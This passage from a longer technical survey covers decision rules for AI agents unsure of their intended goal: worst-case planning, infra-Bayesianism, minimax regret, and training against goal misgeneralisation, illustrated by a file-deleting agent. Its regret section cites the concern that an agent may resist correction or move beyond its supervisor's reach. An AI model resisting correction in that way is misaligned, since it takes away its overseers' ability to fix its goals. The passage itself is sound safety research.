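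Unlike averaging, worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate reward has its zero point. In the files example, suppose we measure every action relative to Leave, so that Leave scores 0 under both goals. The lower expectations are then −1.4 for Delete, −1.2 for Archive and 0 for Leave, so the agent leaves the files. Relative to Delete, Archive has −2.2 and Leave −3.4, so the agent deletes them. Relative to Archive, Delete has −0.2 and Leave −1.2, so it archives them. The agent chooses whichever action is the reference point, unless another action beats it under every weighting.

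Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Measuring from the robot's starting state makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Measuring from its typical experience in training makes it fall back on familiar behaviour, and this worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The third option is to measure each path against all the other available paths. The researchers expected the right choice to vary by situation, so the designer has to decide what the agent should do by default.

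In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers counted how often a robot touched lava. In one version, the written reward omitted lava. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both versions. It also did so when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. All methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

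The tests used small simulated grids in which the terrain the designer forgot was always harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if no candidate reward is close to the intended one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the worst-case planning but lets the robot gather more information about the reward.

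### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent that plans for the worst case is protected only against the possibilities it considers. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose hypotheses cannot include a full description of the true environment, because the world is more complex than they are and contains them. A hypothesis in this theory may describe only part of the world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. A household robot, for example, might assign definite probabilities to how objects move but have only a set of distributions for what people will do. An action's value under a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

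Appel and Kosoy compare a learner's reward with the best average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. For two classes of problem, they prove that the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even in the worst case the hypothesis allows. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

The theory differs from plain Γ-maximin mainly in how the agent updates. It replaces each probability distribution μ with an *affine evaluator*, which scores a function f of the agent's whole history as

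a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b.

Here λ scales the distribution and b is a fixed amount. When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of μ in which L happens. It then adds to b the value its plan would have earned, according to μ, if L had not happened. Finally, it rescales all the evaluators together so that a constant 0 is worth 0 and a constant 1 is worth 1.

For example, suppose an agent's plan scores 8 if it rains, and one distribution gives rain a probability of 1/4 while the other gives it 1/2. The day turns out dry, and the agent must choose between action A, which is worth 4 under the first distribution and 2 under the second, and action B, which is worth 3 under both. An agent that conditions each distribution separately and ignores the value the plan would have had in rain chooses B, because 3 is better than A's worst case of 2. An agent that includes that value starts from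 8 × 1/4 = 2 under the first distribution and 8 × 1/2 = 4 under the second. The totals for A are then 2 + 3/4 × 4 = 5 and 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 5, and the totals for B are 4.25 and 5.5. This agent chooses A, because A's worst case of 5 is better than B's 4.25, and it would have made the same choice if it had planned for a dry day in advance.

This update removes a well-known fault of Γ-maximin with ordinary conditioning, which can lead an agent to abandon its own plans and even pay to avoid information. But the update also makes the agent's choice on a dry day depend on what it would have earned in the rain.

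Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When given a single evaluator, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four tests.

In a second task, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm, so the comparison shows the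 danger of a bad prior more than a general weakness of averaging.

A third task was Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds 1, and a predictor puts 10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the task involved no worst case. It tested how the agent handles an environment that responds to its policy.

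The most informative task had two arms, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also had a chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents below always chose the arm with the highest expected reward under their beliefs. Regret here is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median total regret |
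|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. A later section covers trade-off curves, which measure this trade-off between average and worst-case results more fully. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

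All of this work concerns uncertainty about the environment. Appel and Kosoy assume a known reward function, which the agent can compute from its action and what it observes. An agent choosing between goals that are all consistent with its training has no such signal, so it could not learn from experience whether it had guessed right, and their learning guarantees do not carry over. The lower expectation does carry over, because it requires only a set of ways to score an action. The update also carries over, and applies whenever evidence about the goal arrives, such as an engineer's answer. Partial hypotheses could also be useful, because a designer might be able to state that people must not lose files they use and leave the rest of the goal open, without listing every goal that fits.

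### Can the rule recommend against its own use?

One objection to Γ-maximin does not depend on intuitions about particular cases. An agent, or the person building it, can use the rule to choose a decision rule. Pettigrew argues that a correct theory of rational choice could not forbid its own use, and that Γ-maximin sometimes does so when used this way.

Γ-maximin can select one plan in advance but different actions once the agent knows which job it faces. To extend the files example, suppose the agent will face one of two jobs, each with probability 1/2. In the first, it chooses between Delete, which scores 10 for freeing space and 0 for removing what nobody uses, and Leave, which scores 3 and 5. In the second, it chooses between Purge (0 and 10) and Trim (5 and 3). If the agent applies Γ-maximin to each job separately, it selects Leave and Trim, because the lowest expected score across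 the plausible weightings is 3.6 for each of them and 3 for each alternative. Over the two jobs, Leave and Trim average 4 under either goal. Delete and Purge average 5 under either goal, so Γ-maximin selects them if the agent chooses between the two plans in advance.

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) make the point with bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Whatever colour is drawn, Γ-maximin's choices in two equally likely decisions average £5, and the opposite choices average £6.

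They also show that the problem is not confined to specially built cases. Suppose the agent has precise probabilities for the decisions it may face, and these cover enough cases that exact ties almost never matter. Then any plan that Γ-maximin allows is almost certain to match the averaging rule under some single weighting, but its choices in separate decisions often match no single weighting.

One defence is that the rule was meant only for individual decisions, not for choosing between rules. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a general theory, and that any choice between plans has the same structure as some ordinary choice between actions. Another defence is that self-defeat is not enough reason to reject a theory. Fullhart argues this in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, where a self-defeating theory is one that leads people to results that are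 bad by its own aims.

A defender can also change how the agent updates. Pettigrew and colleagues consider this possible but see a drawback, since the agent's opinion about the goal would have to shift when it learned which job it faced, even though the job is no evidence about the goal. The infra-Bayesian update has the same effect but works differently. Suppose an agent planned to choose Delete in the first job and Purge in the second, and then learns that it faces the first. It still counts what Purge would have earned in the second. Before rescaling, Delete then has a lower expectation of 5 and Leave has one of 3.3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

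Applying the rule to whole plans has an advantage when the goal is uncertain, because the same intended goal applies to every job and gains in one can offset losses in another. But it removes much of the caution that made the rule appealing. The rule then chooses Delete and Purge, as would an averaging agent with p = 0.5, and that plan deletes files that people use every day.

The objection is weaker if the agent does not know how likely each job is. If the chance of the first job could be anything from 0 to 1, the lower expectation is 3.6 for the plan of Leave and Trim and 3 for the plan of Delete and Purge. Γ-maximin then recommends the same choices in advance as in each job.

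## Minimising the largest regret

The worst-case rule can reject an action for scoring badly under a goal even when every alternative scores just as badly. *Regret* measures how far an action falls short of the best action available under the same goal. The regret rule, or *minimax regret*, chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Savage suggested this rule but did not endorse it (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*).

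### Regret over goals and regret over weightings

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define the rule for a system that knows only that a user's utility function u lies in some set U. The regret of a decision d under u is

R(d, u) = max over d′ of u(d′) − u(d).

The system finds the largest value of R(d, u) for any u in U and picks the decision for which that value is smallest. It needs no probabilities. In the files example, U contains two goals. The best available score is 10 under "free up space" and 5 under "remove what nobody uses", so the regrets are:

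| Action | Regret under "free up space" | Regret under "remove what nobody uses" | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Archive | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Leave | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The agent archives the files, which an averaging agent would not do under any weighting. But a regret-minimising agent that can randomise does better by deleting the files with probability 7/12 and otherwise leaving them, which gives an expected regret of about 2.9 under either goal.

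Adding a constant to every score in a column raises the best score by the same amount, so the regrets stay the same. The zero point of each goal's scale therefore doesn't affect this rule's choice, though it could change the worst-case rule's choice. The units still matter, as a later section explains.

An agent with a credal set C can also measure regret over weightings. It compares each action with the one that has the highest expected value under the same weighting, and minimises

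max over P in C of { max over b of E_P[score of b] − E_P[score of a] }.

An action's regret is always largest at one end of the range for p. At p = 0.3, Leave is best with 4.4, so Delete falls short by 1.4 and Archive by 1.2. At p = 0.7, Delete is best with 7, so Archive falls short by 2.2 and Leave by 3.4. The largest regrets are 1.4 for Delete, 2.2 for Archive and 3.4 for Leave, so the agent deletes the files.

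The two versions disagree because regret over goals compares the agent with someone who knows the goal, while regret over weightings compares it with someone who knows only the correct weighting. At p = 0.5, a person who knew the goal would average 7.5, but no single action averages more than 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this kind of difference *irreducible regret* because no policy available to the agent can remove it. Regret over weightings excludes it. If the range for p is centred on 0.5, the agent switches from Delete to Archive only when the range extends more than 1/3 to each side. Under the worst-case rule, the agent stopped choosing Delete at 0.125.

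*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) applies a similar idea to statistical learning. It assumes that the data a model is used on are an unknown reweighting of its training data, and the aim is to bound regret for every reweighting in a given family.

### A game against an adversary who picks the reward

Regan and Boutilier apply regret over goals to an agent that acts over many steps. The user has given only partial information about the reward, such as an upper and a lower bound for each action in each state. A policy's value is again the sum of its rewards weighted by discounted visits, written r·f for a policy f and a reward function r. The agent solves

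min over f, max over r, max over g of (r·g − r·f),

where r is any reward function that fits the information and g is any rival policy.

Minimising the largest regret is a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function and rival policy that make the agent's regret largest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than δ, whichever possible reward function is the true one.

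The agent cannot solve this game one step at a time, because the adversary could then choose a different reward function at each step, even though the user has only one. Regan and Boutilier alternate between two calculations. The first finds the policy whose largest regret over a short list of reward functions is smallest. The second searches all the possible reward functions for the one that gives that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. The process stops when the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

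In the files example, suppose the list starts with only "remove what nobody uses". The agent leaves the files, with no regret. The adversary responds with "free up space", under which leaving them has a regret of 7. With both goals on the list, the agent archives the files, and the adversary cannot raise its regret above 4. (Regan and Boutilier allow random policies, so their method would return the lottery between Delete and Leave.)

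Searching for the worst reward function requires a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. An approximation that allowed fractional values was much faster, with an average error well under 10%. Worst-case policies take less computation, but in tests on 20 random problems, they fell much further short of the true optimum than policies that minimised the largest regret. In these tests, the system also asked the user questions and could choose them to reduce regret.

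### Succeeding wherever success is possible

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case in which the worst-case rule seems to choose badly. One policy scores 0 in both of two possible environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule chooses the first policy because its lowest score is 0 and the other's is −1. The regret rule chooses the second because its largest regret is 1 and the other's is 100.

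They prove a more general result. Suppose every score counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either group. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the regret rule selects such a policy.

A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible always has a regret smaller than the gap, because it and its best rival both succeed in those cases and both fail in all others. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise the largest regret.

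Averaging can reject such a policy however the environments are weighted. In another of their examples, a safe policy scores 75 in each of five environments, and any score of 75 or more is a success. Five risky policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each policy. Whatever the probabilities, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more, so an averaging agent never chooses the safe one. The regret rule chooses the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy.

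But this argument works only if the agent cannot randomise. If it picks one of the five risky policies at random, its expected score is 80 everywhere and its largest expected regret is only 20. An agent that minimises its largest expected regret would prefer this lottery to the safe policy, and would fail one time in five. The theorem does not cover lotteries, because their expected scores can fall in the gap between success and failure.

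For an agent choosing between goals, the theorem would apply if some action were acceptable under every candidate goal and unacceptable results were much worse than acceptable ones. The files example does not meet these conditions, because the widest gap between scores, from 6 to 10, is only 4 points, while the scores below that gap have a spread of 6.

Dennis and colleagues used regret to choose training environments. An adversary builds mazes that the agent and a second agent both try to solve, and its score is the second agent's reward minus the first's. It gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents fail. An adversary trained only to minimise the agent's reward would be rewarded for walling off the goal.

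### Training an agent to pursue the intended goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of training against goal misgeneralisation. They call each configuration of the environment a *level*. In a *distinguishing* level, an agent can pursue some unintended goal perfectly and still score more than a set amount, C, below the best score for the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly also pursues the intended one perfectly.

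Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal perfectly in every level. When distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels in use, this policy falls short of the best average score for the intended goal by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that is perfect in all the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss during training is at most ε. For example, with a tolerance of 1%, training in which 0.5% of levels are distinguishing may produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal.

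The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest regret over levels. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its average score is within ε of the best under every mix of those levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, and the minimum is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε under any mix. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best under every mix has a largest regret of at most ε.

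The researchers tested these ideas on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze:

- *Cheese in the Corner*: The mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones.
- *Cheese on a Dish*: The cheese is on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and away from it in distinguishing ones. The mouse's input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn.
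- *Keys and Chests*: The mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it needs.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mix. One regret-based method, prioritised level replay, stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the mouse on those. Another, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels, although in the main tests these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. To estimate regret, the researchers subtracted the mouse's current average score from the best possible score. They either calculated that best score exactly or used the highest score the mouse had achieved in the level.

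With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In *Cheese on a Dish*, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in *Cheese in the Corner* at 1%, some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact best scores learned the intended goal in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Level replay with estimated best scores was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

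These methods failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary seldom or never found any to store. ACCEL succeeded even when the original mix contained none, if the researchers let its edits create them. In *Cheese on a Dish*, longer ordinary training eventually worked when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

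Regret estimates caused the clearest failure in *Keys and Chests*, where ACCEL with estimated best scores did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely gets a high score there by chance. Its highest past score is therefore well below what is possible, and the estimate understates its regret. As a result, the adversary neglected the levels that would have corrected the mouse, and ACCEL's greater freedom to fill its store made the error worse.

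Training for the worst case also failed, for the reason Dennis and colleagues had given. For most mixes in *Cheese in the Corner*, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The mouse did not learn to solve even the non-distinguishing levels reliably.

### Why this does not choose between goals

In this work, the adversary varies the environment and the reward stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. They do not assume that anyone knows the unintended goal in advance.

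Applied to the files example, their method would search for batches of files on which the agent performs badly. It might find files still in use and add them to the training. But this would help only if the reward for deleting those files already reflected what the engineer wanted. If it did, "free up space" and "remove what nobody uses" would no longer fit the training equally well. If the agent first met such files after training, the method would give it no way to choose between the two goals. Regan and Boutilier's game addresses that choice, because its adversary picks the reward.

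The assumption of a reliable reward is also hard to meet when a model has to learn the reward from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low average error on test data and still lead to high regret when an agent optimises it. Optimisation changes which situations the agent encounters, and the learned reward may be wrong in the new ones. Regret-based training could make this problem worse because it concentrates on rare situations.

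### Options the agent does not choose

Adding an action can change the agent's choice even if the agent does not take the new action. Suppose it could also lock the files against deletion, which scores 0 under "free up space" and 10 under "remove what nobody uses". The best score under the second goal is now 10, so the largest regrets become 10 for Delete, 8 for Archive, 7 for Leave and 10 for Lock. The agent switches from Archive to Leave. With regret over weightings, it switches from Delete to Leave.

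Removing an option can have the same effect. If the agent can only delete or archive the files, the largest regret is 2 for deleting and 4 for archiving, so it deletes them. It archives them in the original example only because it can also leave them alone.

Adding an option can change how the regret rule ranks Archive against Leave. Many decision theorists consider this irrational, since it violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The averaging and worst-case rules score each action separately, so a new option cannot change how they rank the existing ones.

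A defender of the rule can reply that the option to lock the files is relevant because it raises the best available score to 10 for designers who wanted the files kept in use, and so increases the regret of archiving. But the agent will not lock the files, and its ability to do so is no evidence about what the designers wanted. The rule's sensitivity to unchosen options is also a practical problem, because a software agent gains options whenever it gets a new tool or considers more plans, and someone who controls its list of options could steer its choice.

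Designers could prevent this by measuring regret against a fixed benchmark for each goal. The rule would then be the same as the worst-case rule with each goal's zero point set at its benchmark, and the designers would have to justify their choice of benchmarks.

### Regret that no policy can avoid

The regret rule ranks an agent only by its largest regret in any case. If some of that regret is unavoidable, the agent can do needlessly badly in other cases without affecting its ranking. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the resulting problem in training *regret stagnation*.

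In one example, some mazes are T-shaped, with a goal in one arm that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0 and has a regret of 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes therefore has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none of them. The adversary that selects the training mazes also keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn.

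One test of this used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling any other gives −1, but these rewards are ten times larger when the agent cannot see which lever is correct. Guessing then has an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, whereas ignoring a visible answer has a regret of at most 2. The agent trained on high-regret levels therefore practised almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and it did not learn to use the answer when it was visible.

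Beukman and colleagues' remedy, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, works in rounds. It first finds a policy that minimises the largest regret, then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. Next, it minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing behaviour only in other situations, and it repeats this step until it has covered every level. They prove that each round preserves the overall guarantee and never increases the largest regret over the levels that remain.

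An algorithm based on this idea chose the correct lever whenever it was visible. Its average scores when controlling four simulated robot bodies ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for standard regret-based training. But the researchers designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, which they say has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. The algorithm must also be given information about which situations can arise in each level, which may be impractical.

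Unavoidable regret matters more when the agent is choosing between goals. If the candidate goals have no best action in common, every choice has some regret under at least one of them. Suppose two ways of archiving the files score the same under both goals, but one erases the files' edit history. If erasing it had a regret of 3.5 under a third possible goal and keeping it had none, the regret rule would still treat the two ways as equal, because both already have a regret of 4 under one of the first two goals.

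The level-by-level remedy would not help here, because it can change behaviour only where the agent can tell the cases apart, and an agent choosing between goals sees the same files whichever goal is correct. As an extension of their work, Beukman and colleagues suggest comparing the second-largest regrets whenever the largest are equal. This would solve the problem by making the agent keep the edit history.

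### Large sets of goals and irreversible choices

Even the smallest possible largest regret can be very large. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with *proportional regret*, which divides the value a policy loses by the difference between the best and worst attainable values:

(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value).

The share of attainable value that a policy loses is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If we reverse a goal, so that its best results become its worst, a policy that lost a share x now loses 1 − x. One of these shares must be at least 1/2, so if the set of possible goals contains both a goal and its reverse, no policy can guarantee to lose less than half of the attainable value. In the files example, an even lottery between Delete and Leave loses exactly half under each goal, and Archive loses up to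 60%.

One reply to Turner's bound is that training rules out most reversals. If a mouse learned to reach cheese during training, its behaviour is inconsistent with the goal of avoiding cheese. But the results of Skalse and colleagues imply that two goals can agree throughout training and be opposites in a new environment, so the bound could apply there even though the training was informative.

A better reply is that people can correct the agent later. Turner considers a supervisor who can switch the agent to the best policy for the true goal after t steps. If the agent can always return to its starting point within k steps, its proportional regret is at most

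1 − γ^(t+k),

where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.99 and t and k both equal to 10, the agent loses at most about 18% of the attainable value under any goal. Turner acknowledges that assuming such complete control is optimistic, because an agent may resist correction or move out of its supervisor's reach.

A supervisor's correction does not help if the agent must make an irreversible choice first. In Turner's example, the agent's first step takes it permanently to one of two states, and the possible goals include one that favours the first state and another that favours the second. Whichever state the agent enters, its proportional regret is 1 under one of these goals, so minimising the largest regret offers no useful guarantee.

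The files example is less severe because the agent can archive the files or leave them alone until someone corrects it, whereas deleting them may be permanent. The regret rule reflects this difference only if the designers score whole courses of action, including what the agent could still do after a correction.

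## Rules that leave several actions permissible

The averaging, worst-case and regret rules each select one action unless there is a tie, and for the files they did not all select the same one. Some theorists think a rule should not rank the actions when the evidence does not support a ranking.

Isaac Levi held that a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when evidence is thin, and the statistician Peter Walley took a similar view. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes both and argues against them. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal from maximal actions, which lets an agent choose without a full ranking. An action is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is strictly better. If the agent cannot rank Delete against Leave, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and the agent can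 reasonably take either.

Some of the actions that such a rule permits may be better than others. *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley, 2015) compares applying the rule to a vegetarian crossing the meat dishes off a menu. The vegetarian may still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others.

### Three tests for rejecting an action

Write Low(a) for the lower expectation of action a over the credal set C, and High(a) for its highest expected value.

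- *Interval dominance* rejects a if High(a) < Low(b) for some alternative b.
- *Maximality* rejects a if a single alternative b has E_P[b] > E_P[a] for every P in C.
- *E-admissibility* (E for "expectation") keeps a only if some P in C gives E_P[a] ≥ E_P[b] for every alternative b.

Maximality permits an action if it does at least as well as each rival under some weighting, which can be different for each rival. E-admissibility requires a single weighting under which the action does at least as well as all its rivals.

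When p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value ranges of Delete, Archive and Leave overlap, so interval dominance rules out none of them. Maximality also permits all three, because in each pair, each action has the higher expected value for some p in the range. E-admissibility permits only Delete and Leave, because Archive doesn't have the highest expected value for any p in the range.

If p runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, maximality rules out Archive too, since Delete now has a higher expected value throughout the range. Interval dominance still permits Archive because its highest expected value, 4.4, exceeds the best guaranteed value, Delete's 4. As Troffaes notes, more definite beliefs leave fewer permissible actions under all three tests. Narrowing the range never makes a rejected action permissible again under these tests, whereas under the worst-case rule the same narrowing replaced Leave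 with Delete.

Troffaes removes dominated actions before applying any of the tests. Bradley uses a coin of unknown bias to show why this is needed. A bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads is better than one that pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. But if the coin is certain to land heads, or certain to land tails, the two bets are worth the same, so the worse bet is tied for best in both cases.

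### How the rules fit together

Every E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action survives interval dominance. The proofs take a line or two each:

- If a is best under some weighting P, no rival beats it under P. So no rival beats it under every weighting, and a is maximal.
- If High(a) < Low(b), then under every weighting E_P[a] ≤ High(a) < Low(b) ≤ E_P[b]. So whatever interval dominance rejects, maximality rejects too.

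The worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, also chooses only maximal actions. If b beats a under every weighting, then a does even worse than b at the weighting where b does worst, so Low(a) < Low(b) and Γ-maximin does not choose a. But its choice is not always E-admissible. The opposite rule, *Γ-maximax*, chooses the action with the highest High(a). This action is always E-admissible, because no rival can exceed its value at the weighting where it does best.

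Regret over goals has no place in this order because it does not use the credal set. When p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, it still selects Archive, even though Delete does better under every weighting in that range.

Troffaes illustrates the differences with six options that depend on the coin mentioned earlier, whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
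|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | keeps | rejects | rejects |

Interval dominance, the weakest test, rules out option 4 because its expected value is always below the sure 2.35 from option 5. Option 6 passes interval dominance but fails maximality, because option 1 is slightly better at every probability in the range. Γ-maximax selects option 2. Γ-maximin selects option 5, which is not E-admissible because it is not the best option at any probability. Option 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 2/5, option 3 is best from 2/5 to 2/3, and option 1 is best above 2/3.

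The tests also differ in how much computation they need. With n options, interval dominance requires 2n bounds on expected values, and maximality requires n² − n, one for each ordered pair. For 100 options, that is 200 bounds against 9,900. Finding each bound usually means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. E-admissibility takes n linear programs, each with extra constraints for the rival options. If the agent can also randomise, the number of programs can grow as fast as n! in the worst case.

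Interval dominance never rejects a maximal action and takes little computation, so Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter. It is a poor final test for an agent that acts over many steps, because it does not work with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem backwards from its last step.

### Would a coin toss be better than archiving?

As the discussion of Wald's theorem showed, a fair coin toss between Delete and Leave beats Archive under both goals. So does any lottery between them that deletes the files with probability between 3/7 and 3/5. Troffaes makes the same argument against option 5, since choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 otherwise yields an expected 2.4 whichever way the coin in his example lands. No lottery can beat an E-admissible action under every weighting.

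The people who use the files might not prefer the toss. It wins on its average score, but they get only one of its two outcomes. If the coin selects Delete and they needed the files, the score is 0, whereas archiving would have scored 2. The agent also has to follow the coin's result, even though maximality does not rank deleting the files above archiving them.

One reply is that the scores already include how bad each result is, so an even chance of 0 or 5 is better than a sure 2. If that seems wrong, the 0 for deleting files in use may be too high. If that score is below −2, no lottery between Delete and Leave beats Archive under both goals. Archive is then the best action for some values of p just above 0.5, so E-admissibility permits it. Designers who worry about permanent loss can therefore account for it in the table. They may still object to the lottery itself, because a company that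 deletes someone's work should be able to give a reason for it.

E-admissibility forbids the agent to archive the files but permits it to delete them without tossing a coin, even if it has no means of randomising. Bradley doubts that a lottery should count against an available action when the agent cannot choose the lottery. Under E-admissibility, Archive is also permissible when the only alternative is Delete, and when the only alternative is Leave, but not when both are available. This violates a consistency condition of Sen's, which requires an action that is acceptable in each of two sets of options to be acceptable when the sets are combined. Maximality satisfies the condition, which is one reason Bradley prefers it.

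One argument for E-admissibility here is that, whatever the right weighting is, either Delete or Leave does better than Archive, but the agent does not know which. E-admissibility can also exclude cautious actions when more extreme ones become available. If the agent can lock the files, which scores 0 and 10, Leave is no longer best at any value of p, and only deleting and locking remain permissible. For an agent that cannot randomise, or whose owners do not want it to, maximality seems the better test.

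### What comparing actions in pairs misses

Maximality tests an action against one rival at a time. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) asked when such tests are enough to identify the actions that are best under some weighting. Without lotteries they often are not. Archive, for example, passes every pairwise test but is not best under any weighting. With lotteries, the tests are enough if the credal set is *closed*, meaning that it includes its boundary, as the range from 0.3 to 0.7 does. Then, if an action is not best under any weighting, a single lottery over actions that are best under some weighting beats it under every weighting. Walley had already proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree in this case.

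Schervish and colleagues found that the agreement can break down when part of the boundary is missing. Their example has three states, which could be three goals with weights p₁, p₂ and p₃. The options are:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

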